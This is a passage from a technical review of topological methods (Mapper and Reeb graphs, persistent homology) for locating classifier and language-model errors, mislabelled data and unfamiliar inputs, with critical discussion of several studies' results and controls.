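dog: 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.5)/3 = 0.125

Dividing by the total gives 0.25 for cat and 0.75 for dog. The model gave cat a probability of 0.60, so it predicts cat for c, and the estimated error is 0.75. The table compares this estimate with the estimates after each of the two possible splits.

| Photograph | Model's answer | All links kept | Split after smoothing | Split without smoothing |
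|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | cat | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| c | cat | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| d | dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If c really shows a dog, the split after smoothing improves the estimate by removing the misleading link to b. The split without smoothing separates c from d and e, the photographs that would have revealed the mistake. The Reeb network can therefore make the error estimate better or worse, depending on which links it keeps.

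### Wrong predictions: the Swiss roll and BRCA1

Liu and colleagues divided the Swiss roll into three classes by position along the spiral. They trained a small graph neural network, which uses each point's neighbours as well as its own features, on 10% of the points. The GTDA estimate identified the network's errors with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the network's own uncertainty (one minus the probability it assigned to its answer). This is a single small dataset, and it suits the method unusually well because nearby points on the spiral nearly always have the same label.

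A harder test used variants of BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast cancer. Liu and colleagues took 23,376 records from ClinVar, a public database of gene variants, and ran the normal and mutated DNA sequences through an existing model of gene activity. They used the differences between the two outputs as 5,313 coordinates for each variant. A logistic regression trained on half the records then classified variants as harmful or not. GTDA's error estimate predicted the regression's mistakes with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.66 for the regression's own uncertainty.

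They also switched the model's answer whenever the estimated error was larger than the probability of that answer. This raised accuracy on the test half from 0.78 to 0.86, so the spread labels combined with the regression classified variants better than the regression alone. Part of GTDA's advantage here probably comes from comparing a weak classifier with a better one, and the advantage might shrink with a stronger starting model.

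The AUC of 0.90 may also be too high if it includes the training half, which Liu and colleagues don't specify. On that half, the estimate separates errors from correct answers almost perfectly by construction. A training example starts with a score of 1 for its own label and gets half of that back at every step, so that label always keeps at least half the support. The estimated error is therefore at least 0.5 for every training example the model gets wrong and at most 0.5 for every one it gets right. This also helps explain why switching answers raised training accuracy from 0.87 to 0.98.

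The gain in test accuracy avoids this problem, but duplicate records may have inflated it. Some records give positions in one version of the human reference genome, while others use a later version. If the same variant appears under both, a random split would often put one copy in each half, and the test copy would have a near-identical neighbour with the right label. The preprint doesn't mention removing such pairs.

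The BRCA1 work includes a version of the shuffling control that was missing from "Fibers of Failure". In the real Reeb network, separate pieces corresponded to different stretches of the gene. Liu and colleagues shuffled the variants' activations, left the lenses unchanged, and rebuilt the network 10,000 times. None of the shuffled networks passed their test for this pattern, so the lenses alone didn't produce it. They say the pattern isn't surprising, because the model reads a very long DNA sequence and most variants change only one or two letters of it. However, this control tests only the pattern of gene positions, and there is no similar control for the error estimates.

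### Wrong labels: cassette players and chest X-rays

A model's answer can match the label and still be wrong if the label is wrong. Liu and colleagues' results on photographs and chest X-rays are about finding wrong labels, which is a different task from predicting the model's mistakes.

While browsing the Imagenette map, the researchers noticed seven training images labelled "cassette player" that were really photos of cars, in a region where the model mostly predicted "gas pump". They suspect the images came from car advertisements that mentioned a cassette player. When they then trained 100 versions of the classifier, the average version disagreed with the label on only 1.3 of the seven images, so a list of apparent errors would have missed most of them.

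For each version, they checked whether the seven images were in the same piece of the Reeb network, close together, and next to images from another class. All seven met these criteria in 74 versions, six in 22, five in 2, and four in the remaining 2. None of 10,000 randomly chosen groups of seven images met them.

This shows that the group is stable, but the test was easier than it sounds. Liu and colleagues retrained only the classifier's last layer and built the neighbour graph from the layers before it. The graph should therefore have been nearly identical in all 100 versions, with only the class probabilities changing. Random groups are also a weak comparison, since photographs of cars are likely to be close together in any graph that uses these activations. The researchers wrote the criteria after finding the seven images, so the result doesn't show how often GTDA would reveal an unknown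 group.

The chest X-ray experiment provides better evidence because it has expert labels to check against. The dataset contains 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, with labels text-mined automatically from radiologists' reports. Experts had reviewed 810 of the test images and found that 222 were wrongly labeled as normal or abnormal.

To find these labels, Liu and colleagues compared the estimated error with the apparent error, which is 1 if the model's answer differs from the original label and 0 if it agrees. They flagged a label when the two errors differed by more than 0.5. With only two classes, this difference doesn't depend on the model's answer. Suppose an X-ray has the label "abnormal", and the spread training labels give 0.3 support to abnormal and 0.7 to normal. If the model answers "abnormal", the estimated error is 0.7 and the apparent error is 0. If it answers "normal", the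 estimated error is 0.3 and the apparent error is 1, so the difference is still 0.7.

A flag therefore means that the labels of nearby training X-rays mostly differ from the test X-ray's original label. The model's activations and probabilities still determine which X-rays count as nearby.

GTDA flagged 265 of the 810 labels, and the experts confirmed that 138 of these were wrong. A random selection of 265 images would have included about 73 wrong labels. GTDA missed 84 wrong labels and flagged 127 correct ones. A hospital that used it to decide which labels to recheck first would find errors almost twice as fast as by random selection, but about half the labels it rechecked would be correct.

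GTDA's results varied across the map. In the piece with the most reviewed images (53), 14 of its 17 flags were right, and it found 14 of the 18 wrong labels. Among the 208 reviewed images in pieces without any wrong labels, it incorrectly flagged 33.

The AUC for finding wrong labels was 0.75, against 0.60 for self-confidence, the probability that the model gives to the original label. Self-confidence is a reasonable but not strong baseline. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) uses it to rank suspicious labels in its simplest baseline. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested confident learning, a widely used method based on the same kind of probabilities, on 40,000 scanned pages with reviewed labels. With default settings, it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels.

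The X-ray result applies to test labels, which the model never saw in training. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines the harder case of wrong labels in the training set, after image classifiers had learned to reproduce 99–100% of them. A vote among an image's ten nearest neighbours found the wrong labels with a mean AUC of 0.733, below the 0.838 for the model's loss. A score based on the pattern of each example's gradients reached 0.949. Memorising a wrong label moves the image's activations away from its true class, so the neighbours no longer reveal the mistake.

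GTDA also relies on neighbours in activation space, so it probably has the same weakness once a model has memorised its labels. Its flagging rule wouldn't work on training labels anyway, because a training example's own label always keeps at least half the support. The difference therefore can't exceed the 0.5 threshold unless the researchers rescale the estimates.

Labels can also cause errors when they are not wrong but overlap. Liu and colleagues mapped a graph neural network's predictions for 39,747 computer products on Amazon, in ten categories. Many estimated errors fell where "Routers" met "Networking Products" and where "Data Storage" met "Computer Components". These mixed regions contained modems, wireless access points and internal hard drives, which could reasonably belong to either category. USB drives and other external storage caused less confusion. A second network showed the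 same problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that better algorithms are unlikely to help much unless someone redefines the categories, which seems right for these products.

The preprint uses doubtful labels to explain GTDA's own mistakes in the BRCA1 data. The estimated error differed from the apparent error by more than 0.5 for 2,031 records, spread over 771 nodes. Of these nodes, 662 (86%) contained at least one record with insignificant or conflicting evidence about whether the variant is harmful. The preprint doesn't report how many of the other nodes contained such a record, so these counts can't show that doubtful labels caused the wrong estimates. If 10% of all records were doubtful and scattered at random, about 88% of nodes with 20 records would contain at least one.

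### What the topology adds

The error estimate is very close to a standard method called label spreading. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues, in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, joined points by similarity and repeated the update

F(t+1) = αS F(t) + (1 − α)Y

Y contains the known labels and S is a symmetric version of the neighbour average. Zhou and colleagues also tested a variant that replaces S with D⁻¹W, where W holds the similarities between points. This variant is GTDA's update when W is a table of links. Zhou and colleagues ran their method until it settled and set α to 0.99, which lets labels influence distant points in a cluster. GTDA's α of 0.5 keeps that influence local, so its estimate makes less use of the cloud's overall shape than ordinary label spreading can.

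Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can give similar error estimates or even correct the predictions. They cite *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2020), which describes a method that doesn't use topology. The method starts with a simple classifier, spreads its known errors on the training data over a graph, and uses the result to adjust the predictions for unlabelled points. A second round of spreading then smooths the corrected predictions. The method beat the best graph neural network in the comparison on seven of nine datasets, including one with 2.4 million products.

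Label spreading also works directly on image activations. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), a single round of spreading over nearest neighbours corrected most of the wrong labels deliberately added to three image datasets. On one of them, too many rounds or neighbours made the results worse.

The most useful experiment would be to run GTDA's update twice, once on the original neighbour graph and once on the graph left after the Reeb network removes links. The difference in AUC would measure what the topology contributes to the error estimate. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison. They compare GTDA's AUC only with those of estimates based on the model's probabilities, so the gains could come entirely from the training labels of nearby examples.

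They do compare how well the two graphs keep BRCA1 variants from the same part of the gene together. For each variant, they measured what share of the variants within three links came from the same protein-coding stretch, and what share had a nearby starting position. The Reeb network scored higher than the original neighbour graph on both. But removing links usually leaves fewer variants within three links, and a smaller neighbourhood tends to cover a shorter stretch of the gene. A fair test would compare neighbourhoods of the same size.

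Liu and colleagues' main argument for the topology is that people can inspect it. The Reeb network shows a user which training examples support a prediction and which nearby ones contradict it, whereas label spreading gives only a score. They also used Reeb networks to compare image classifiers on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The older AlexNet recognised screwdrivers reliably only when both the handle and the tip were clearly visible, while ResNet-50 also recognised them from partial views. However, ResNet-50 often answered "chain" when a photograph showed both a hook and a chain.

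These are specific failure patterns that an accuracy score for the whole class wouldn't show. A researcher still has to find them by looking through the map, and a drawing of the ordinary neighbour graph might reveal them too. Liu and colleagues compared GTDA's maps with those of t-SNE and UMAP, two common methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, but they didn't measure whether people find more problems with one method than with another.

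*MAPLE* (2026) extends the idea of predicting from topological neighbourhoods. It predicts an outcome by averaging over an input's neighbourhood in a Mapper graph instead of a fixed number of nearest points. These neighbourhoods can have irregular shapes. The classifier provably approaches the lowest possible error rate as the data grow, provided the neighbourhoods meet certain conditions on their size and diameter. Ordinary nearest-neighbour classifiers have a similar guarantee, so the theorem doesn't show that Mapper neighbourhoods give better predictions on datasets of realistic size.

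## Mapper graphs of language-model embeddings

When an image classifier reads a five as an eight, naming the two digits describes the mistake. A language model's mistakes are rarely so easy to describe, so a group of failed questions helps users only if someone can put into words what the questions have in common. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues tried to automate this in 2023. They grouped questions by their embeddings, had a language model describe each group, and taught people the descriptions so they would know when to distrust GPT-3.5. The teaching didn't improve people's accuracy when they answered exam questions with the model's help.

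Stringham and colleagues looked for the reason. They compared Mapper directly with three other ways of finding and describing failures, and scored all four against failure patterns they already knew.

### The known failure patterns

The comparison uses questions that already had topic labels. MathCAMPS has 4,900 school mathematics problems, each matched to one of 49 curriculum standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions sorted by subject, and Stringham and colleagues used its mathematics and health subjects. They counted a standard or subject as a known failure pattern for a model if the model's error ratio on it was at least 0.5.

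The number of patterns varied. On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 had five, which covered 37.6%. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 had two in health, which covered 36.7% of its errors there. In mathematics, all five subjects counted as patterns, so a method could recover every known pattern by describing the subjects, without using any information about which answers were wrong.

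### Building the graph and merging its nodes

The lens is the length of each question's embedding, √(Σ xᵢ²). Stringham and colleagues divide the range of lengths into 100 intervals with 50% overlap. They cluster the embeddings within each interval using DBSCAN, which groups points in dense areas and discards isolated ones. They take these settings from *Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2025), a tool for exploring word embeddings.

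This graph is built without the correct answers, whereas "Fibers of Failure" used the error as one of its lenses. If errors are concentrated in a few nodes here, the lens can't be the cause.

Researchers often choose length as a lens because it indicates how strongly a network responds to an input. That reasoning applies only to the network's own activations. Outsiders can't read the activations of GPT or Claude models, so the embeddings must come from another model, which the paper doesn't name. Many text-embedding models scale every embedding to length 1. If the paper used one of those, the lens would give every question the same value and couldn't distinguish between them.

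The errors come in at the next step. Any node with at least one wrong answer is a candidate, and its score is

error score(G) = error ratio(G) × coverage(G) = w² / (cW)

where w and c are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the group and W is the number of wrong answers in the whole dataset. The algorithm merges two candidates if an edge joins them and the merged group has a higher score, and it stops when no merge raises the score. In the invented example below, the model makes 20 errors in total. Nodes A and B share one question that it got wrong, and nodes B and C share one that it got right.

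| Group | Wrong | Right | Error ratio | Coverage | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 12 | 17 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The algorithm merges A with B even though the error ratio falls from 1.5 to 1, because coverage rises by more. It leaves C out. For two groups with no questions in common, and with error ratios r₁ and r₂, some algebra shows that adding group 2 raises the score of group 1 exactly when

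r₂ (2 + w₂/w₁) > r₁

A neighbour with half the group's error ratio therefore always qualifies. This loose criterion favours broad regions over narrow ones with a very high error rate. The formula also fails for a node with no right answers, because its score is infinite. Such nodes are likely, since a cluster can contain as few as three questions, but the paper gives no rule for them.

Finally, Stringham and colleagues keep as many of the highest-scoring regions as there are known patterns, and ask GPT-4o to describe in one sentence the questions the model got wrong in each region. Someone looking for unknown failures wouldn't know how many regions to keep. GPT-4o also doesn't see the questions in the region that the model got right, so its description may fit those just as well.

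### Mapper against three other methods

Direct prompting doesn't use the embeddings. It gives GPT-4o all the incorrectly answered questions at once and has it list the patterns it finds. D5, a method for describing how two collections of text differ, has GPT-4o compare the incorrectly answered questions with the correctly answered ones, propose differences, and check them against individual questions. IntegrAI, Mozannar and colleagues' original method, clusters the embeddings into regions that each hold 3% to 20% of the data, and refines each region's description using questions that seem to fit the description but lie outside the region.

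Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). For the standard on multiplying and dividing fractions, a description that mentioned multiplying or dividing a mix of fractions and whole numbers got a 4, while one that stressed adding and subtracting fractions got a 2. Stringham and colleagues consider a description rated 4 detailed enough to teach, and say those rated 3 often leave out something important. A human judge's ratings differed from o3-mini's by 0.051 on average, but the comparison covered only direct prompting.

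| Model and dataset | Known patterns | Mapper | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | none | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.00 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.62 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.67 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.00 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.53 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 |
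| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 1.67 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| Average without GPT-4o | | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Average without GPT-4o or MMLU mathematics | | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Mapper came second on average, clearly behind simply showing GPT-4o the errors. Its lead over D5 and IntegrAI comes entirely from MMLU mathematics, where describing the subjects was enough. Without that row, the three methods are practically tied at about 3, below the level that Stringham and colleagues consider good enough to teach. Mapper's worst result was on MMLU health, where its descriptions hardly matched the two known patterns at all. (Virology was hard for every method, and none of them got a 4 for it.)

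The paper doesn't explain why GPT-4o has no Mapper score. GPT-4o had only one known pattern, so perhaps its errors were too few or too scattered to form a usable region, but that is a guess.

Six scores are also limited evidence. The four models with Mapper scores on MathCAMPS answered the same questions, so those scores probably come from one graph with different errors marked on it. The paper's error margins come from running the o3-mini judge three times without repeating the search for patterns, so it's unclear how much the scores would change if someone repeated the whole procedure.

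It is also somewhat unclear how the score is computed. Stringham and colleagues call it recall, which normally means finding the best description for each known pattern. But in the worked example in their appendix, they find the best pattern for each description. If the score is computed that way, five descriptions of the same pattern could all score high even if the other four patterns were not recovered.

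The researchers repeated the test after adding the tested models' written reasoning to the questions. Mapper's average over the same six pairs stayed at 3.2, while direct prompting fell to 3.3, mostly because its scores dropped for Claude 3 Opus and MMLU health. D5 fell to 2.6 and IntegrAI stayed at 2.9. The advantage of direct prompting therefore depends somewhat on what the prompt includes.

None of this isolates the contribution of topology. Doing so would require a baseline that groups the same embeddings with ordinary clustering, then uses the same scoring and description prompt. IntegrAI is the closest method in the comparison, but it forms and describes its groups differently.

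The tested models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the Claude 3 family) also date from 2024 or earlier. Current models probably make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, which would make clusters of mistakes harder to find. The model that writes the descriptions would also be much better today. This would help all four methods, but perhaps direct prompting most, because it uses that model to find the patterns as well as describe them.

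*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) goes further than earlier work in using a language model to read errors. The model reads each failed answer alongside the reference answer, identifies the first major error, and writes a short label for the skill that failed. It then groups the labels into broader categories and assigns every error to one. These categories describe what went wrong in the answer rather than what kind of question caused it, so they are more useful to developers than to someone deciding whether to ask the model a question.

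### Whether better descriptions would help users

Stringham and colleagues also tested whether failure descriptions are useful, using descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had generated. They showed 20 people 20 exam questions and asked whether they would use the AI for each. After a lesson on the model's strengths and weaknesses, the participants judged the same questions again, and 18 predicted the model's failures better. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

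The lesson made people worse at judging some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.12 on moral scenarios and from 0.50 to 0.08 on machine learning. The descriptions didn't mention either subject, and participants seem to have applied ones that didn't fit. For example, they had learned that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and may have counted moral scenarios among them. A vague description can therefore do harm, which is a reason not to be satisfied with match scores of around 3.

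### Regions where a classifier is decided

When a text classifier has open weights, researchers can build the graph from the model's own activations. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025), in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, did this with RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model that they trained to recognise offensive tweets. Five people had labelled each tweet, and the majority decided the true label. The tweets were about COVID-19, the 2020 US election and racial justice, so the labellers often disagreed.

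Rair and colleagues took the activations that feed directly into the classifier's final decision, 1,024 numbers per tweet, and built separate graphs for tweets with 3–2, 4–1 and unanimous votes. They used six lenses in turn, none of which uses a test tweet's label: the direction from the average inoffensive tweet to the average offensive one, the first principal component, the largest distance to any training tweet, the length of the activation vector, and two random directions.

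They then measured the purity of each connected piece of the graph, meaning the share of its tweets that have the most common label. For example, if the model classifies all ten tweets in a piece as inoffensive but the labellers marked four of them as offensive, the piece is 100% pure in predictions and 60% pure in true labels. The table gives the share of pieces that were at least 90% pure, averaged over the six lenses.

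| Vote | Test tweets | Accuracy | Pure in predictions | Pure in true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 856 | 61.5% | 98.0% | 31.5% |
| 4–1 | 909 | 82.2% | 98.0% | 54.8% |
| 5–0 | 1,292 | 95.4% | 99.5% | 81.8% |

Within almost every piece of the graph, the model gives every tweet the same label, even in pieces where it is often wrong. The graph therefore shows where the model's predictions are uniform, but not whether they are correct. Anyone who trusted the predictions in a large, uniform piece would be badly misled on tweets where the labellers split 3–2. The model's confidence would not reveal the problem either. It rated a tweet accusing Florida's governor of trying to kill people as inoffensive with 96.4% confidence, although three of five labellers found it offensive.

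High purity in predictions is partly expected, because the classifier computes its answer from the same 1,024 numbers, so tweets with nearly identical activations usually get the same answer. Even the two random lenses gave 95.5% and 94.7% on the 3–2 tweets. High purity isn't guaranteed, though, because a chain of overlapping clusters can cross the boundary between the two classes. On the same tweets, only 59.2% of pieces were pure in predictions with the smaller BERT-Base, and 62.8% with DistilBERT. Rair and colleagues say that the other models show the same pattern, which is true of the gap between predictions and labels but not of the 98% figure.

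Even the 31.5% of pieces with pure labels may not be reliable regions. The clustering method accepts clusters of two tweets, and small groups are often uniform by chance. If each true label independently matched the prediction 61.5% of the time, a two-tweet piece with one prediction would have uniform labels 53% of the time, and a three-tweet piece 29% of the time. The purity figures also exclude tweets that the clustering method discarded as noise. With the class-direction and principal-component lenses, it discarded about 26% of the 3–2 tweets, and Rair and colleagues think that ambiguous tweets near the boundary were especially likely to be discarded.

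On the 3–2 tweets, the length of the activation vector was the worst lens for true labels, with only 15.4% of pieces pure. Stringham and colleagues chose this lens for their graphs, though they used it on different data and a different kind of embedding.

Grouping the tweets by the labellers' votes locates the errors more directly than the graph does. At the accuracies in the table, the model makes about 550 errors in total, about 330 of them on the 3–2 tweets. Together, the 3–2 tweets have a coverage of about 0.6 and an error ratio of about 0.63, enough to pass Stringham and colleagues' threshold. It's debatable how many of these are real errors, since one changed vote would reverse the true label. New tweets also don't come with five votes, so this grouping can't be used to predict errors on them.

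### Cancer reports and newsgroup posts

In *Topological interpretability for deep learning*, Spannaus, Hanson and colleagues (2023) mapped a convolutional network that reads cancer pathology reports and identifies the organ where the tumour started. Their lenses included the true label, which is the correct organ, and the probability the network gave it. For the digestive organs, the graph had large pieces where the network was accurate and smaller, separate pieces where it did poorly.

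The reports in the catch-all category "other digestive organs" were scattered over many small pieces, and the network often assigned them to a neighbouring organ. Spannaus and colleagues suggest that some of these tumours had spread from elsewhere. As with the overlapping product categories in the Amazon data, the category itself seems to be part of the problem. The separation between accurate and inaccurate pieces comes partly from the lenses, as in "Fibers of Failure". The scattering of the "other digestive organs" reports is more informative because it also depends on their text.

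They repeated the analysis on posts from four internet newsgroups and found separate pieces of atheism and religion posts that the network was likely to confuse. However, they used the 2,438 posts the network had trained on, where its accuracy was nearly 99%, so there were only about 25 to 30 errors to map. Errors on new posts might look quite different.

Spannaus and colleagues mainly wanted to know which words characterise the posts and reports that the network gets right. For each word in the accurate nodes, they calculated its average squared distance to its K nearest neighbours among all the words used in that class:

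d²(x) = (1/K) Σ ‖x − Xᵢ(x)‖²

Here x is the word's embedding and the Xᵢ(x) are its neighbours. A small value means the word is in a dense part of the class's vocabulary. For the space newsgroup, the top words were sensible, such as "moons" and "jovian". For breast cancer, they included "absent", "individual" and "obvious", which reveal little about how the network recognises the disease.

With K at about 300, the list for the atheism newsgroup was mostly email addresses and names. This could mean that the network recognises frequent posters instead of their arguments, a shortcut that would fail on posts by new people. The keyword score can't confirm this, because it measures how densely words are packed, not how much each one affects the prediction. Removing the names and testing the network again would show whether it relies on them.

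### Checking what a language model says about a node

Explainable Mapper and Stringham and colleagues' method both rely on GPT-4o to describe parts of a graph, and a fluent description may be wrong. To check for this, Explainable Mapper makes five altered versions of every sentence in a node, by rephrasing it or changing one word, and keeps only those whose embeddings stay close to the node. GPT-4o then describes the altered sentences, and the tool measures how similar the new description is to the old one. Stringham and colleagues adapted the description step but don't mention using the check.

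A high similarity means that the description is stable, though it may still be wrong. If GPT-4o tends to describe the same superficial feature every time, the check will pass.

The test model was BERT-base, an older and much smaller language model, trained to sort 4,282 prepositions and similar words into 41 categories of meaning. This setup follows TopoBERT (Rathore, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which used Mapper to track how BERT's word embeddings change from layer to layer and during training. According to Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, TopoBERT found a path in the graph along which word positions shifted from the start of the sentence to later in it, as well as groups of identical words with different meanings.

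Explainable Mapper reproduced patterns of this kind. In the fifth layer, for example, "as" in comparisons ("twice as much") and "as" in roles ("as a nurse") formed two separate pieces of the graph. The word "until" also split into two pieces, and GPT-4o's proposed explanation was that they differed in whether the sentence mentioned a precise time. The researchers then used GPT-4o to generate 13 sentences that moved gradually from one piece to the other. The switch between pieces came when "until" moved from early in the sentence to near the end, and the presence of a precise time didn't match the split.

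This check is better than comparing descriptions because it can show that an explanation is false. It would also be easy to apply to groups of failures. If GPT-4o's explanation is that a model fails on questions with negation, a researcher can add negation to questions the model gets right and see whether it starts to fail. None of the Explainable Mapper case studies covers errors, so the tool's value for finding failures is untested.

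### Graphs of learned features

Since 2025, much of the work on language models has moved from graphing inputs to graphing features. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very large collection. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as music albums. A layer often has tens of thousands of features, so researchers use Mapper and similar tools to organise them.

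Each node in such a graph contains features instead of questions. A feature has no right answer, so an error rate has to be added separately, for instance by measuring how often the model is wrong on inputs that activate each feature.

*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a post by BluelightAI, shows an early graph of this kind for the 2019 model GPT-2 Small. In one part, the features progress from abstract relations ("attributed to") to more concrete ones ("connect", "link"). A follow-up comment reports a more useful finding, a large group of features that respond to the previous word in the text. Most of these features had incorrect automatic explanations, and seeing them together made the shared mistake visible, though it was in the explanations and not in the model's answers.

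*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) maps sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model with 26 layers and about 65,000 features per layer. It uses Ball Mapper, a variant of Mapper without a lens, in which the nodes are balls of a fixed radius that together cover all the points. To keep the graph readable, the tool shrinks the radius by 10% at a time until no node has more than five features.

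One node in their graph contained features for sugar, honey and bees, which they interpret as a border between food and animals. A search for "fox" mostly returned features about Fox News. This result shows a weakness of the approach, since the tool finds features by their automatically generated explanations rather than by what they do in the model. When an explanation is wrong, as with the previous-word features in GPT-2, the search will return irrelevant features or miss relevant ones.

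The models studied are now newer but still small. BluelightAI's *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family* covers models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. A cross-layer transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but its features predict what later layers will compute, so they also show how one feature affects another. In *Mapping Concept Evolution*, the company builds graphs from more than 573,000 of these features and traces which earlier features strongly influence a chosen group. This could help explain a failure that has already been found. So far the company offers examples, and it says its impression that the features are unusually clear is anecdotal.

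Researchers have also built feature graphs in other ways. A single sentence can activate thousands of features, so *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) selects only those from one subject area and links the ones that are active together. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) builds a separate graph for each feature of GPT-2 Small from the words that occur together when the feature is active.

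*TopoAlign* (2026) uses Mapper graphs to compare two sets of representations, both as a whole and region by region. Earlier work mostly studied one graph at a time or relied on people to match nodes by eye. If error rates were added to the nodes, the comparison could show whether a failure neighbourhood has disappeared in a new version of a model or only moved.

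## Persistent homology of batches of activations

Persistent homology turns a cloud of activations into a few numbers, so researchers can compare groups of inputs automatically, whereas they have to look through a Mapper graph themselves.

### Simpler shapes in deeper layers

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) found in *Topology of deep neural networks* that a well-trained network makes each class topologically simpler from layer to layer, and much of this research builds on that finding. They measured this with Betti numbers, which count the pieces, loops and hollow spaces in a point cloud at a given scale. They ran most of their experiments on three artificial datasets whose true counts they knew in advance. In one, nine rings from one class interlocked with nine rings from the other. By the final layer, each class had usually become a single piece without holes.

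They also trained networks with ten layers of ten neurons to distinguish one handwritten digit from the other nine. The table shows the sum of all three counts for the digit zero, at the smallest of three scales. The networks differed only in their activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum of inputs. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, leaky ReLU shrinks them, and tanh squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1.

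| Activation function | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |

ReLU can fold separate parts of a cloud onto each other. Tanh is reversible, so in exact arithmetic it can't merge pieces or remove holes. Naitzat and colleagues attribute its effect to rounding, but geometry probably contributes too, because a hole that shrinks below the chosen scale drops out of the count even though it still exists. The results also depend on which scale is chosen. At the largest of the three, the total for the ReLU network was 1 at every layer, including the input, so there was nothing to simplify.

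Layers can stretch or shrink a cloud greatly, which makes ordinary distances hard to compare between layers. Naitzat and colleagues therefore joined each point to its nearest neighbours and defined the distance between two points as the smallest number of links between them. Stretching the whole cloud evenly changes neither the neighbours nor this distance. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) describes a later version of the procedure that also normalises distances to make them comparable between layers.

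The size of the effect depends on the method. Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, worked out which parts of the input a ReLU network maps to the same output, glued those parts together, and counted the remaining holes. This needs no distance in activation space. On toy datasets, the simplification was much more gradual than persistent homology had suggested. Beshkov points out that persistent homology also responds to curvature, to how densely the points sample the shape, and to the choice of distance. (His own method is too expensive for inputs with many dimensions.)

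### Longer lifetimes for unfamiliar images

Datta and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories asked whether the simplification fails for OOD images. If a network simplifies only data like its training data, an unusually complicated batch of activations should indicate unfamiliar inputs.

They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on MNIST, and recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for each image. The OOD images for the first network came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes. Those for the second came from EMNIST, an extended collection of handwritten characters. They drew 50,000 random batches of 25, 50, 100 or 150 images from each dataset and computed the H0 and H1 features of every batch. The table gives the 95% intervals for the average H0 lifetime in batches of 150.

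| Network trained on | Batch drawn from | Average H0 lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 1.452 to 1.586 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 1.529 to 1.719 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (OOD) | 2.272 to 2.460 |
| MNIST | MNIST, training images | 1.000 to 1.118 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 0.996 to 1.113 |
| MNIST | EMNIST (OOD) | 1.303 to 1.460 |

These intervals describe how much the average varies from batch to batch. The OOD intervals are far from overlapping the others, so the average lifetime would almost always distinguish a batch of 150 CIFAR-100 photographs from one of 150 CIFAR-10 test photographs.

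Only the average H0 lifetime separated the groups well. The maximum H0 lifetimes overlapped, and on MNIST they were typically larger for training batches than for OOD batches. Loops had short lifetimes in every group, and these also overlapped a lot. Datta and colleagues note that 150 points may be too few to reveal loops in 512 dimensions.

### The average lifetime is a distance

As in the example of the square, finite H0 lifetimes are the link lengths of a minimum spanning tree. The reason is easier to see with four points at unequal distances: A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (1, 2) and D at (4, 2). The Vietoris-Rips complex adds the links between them from shortest to longest.

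| Link | Length | Effect on the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | joins A and B |
| BC | 2 | joins C to A and B |
| AC | 2.24 | none, since A and C are already connected |
| CD | 3 | joins D to the rest |
| BD | 3.61 | none |
| AD | 4.47 | none |

Three links join separate pieces, so the finite lifetimes are 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2.

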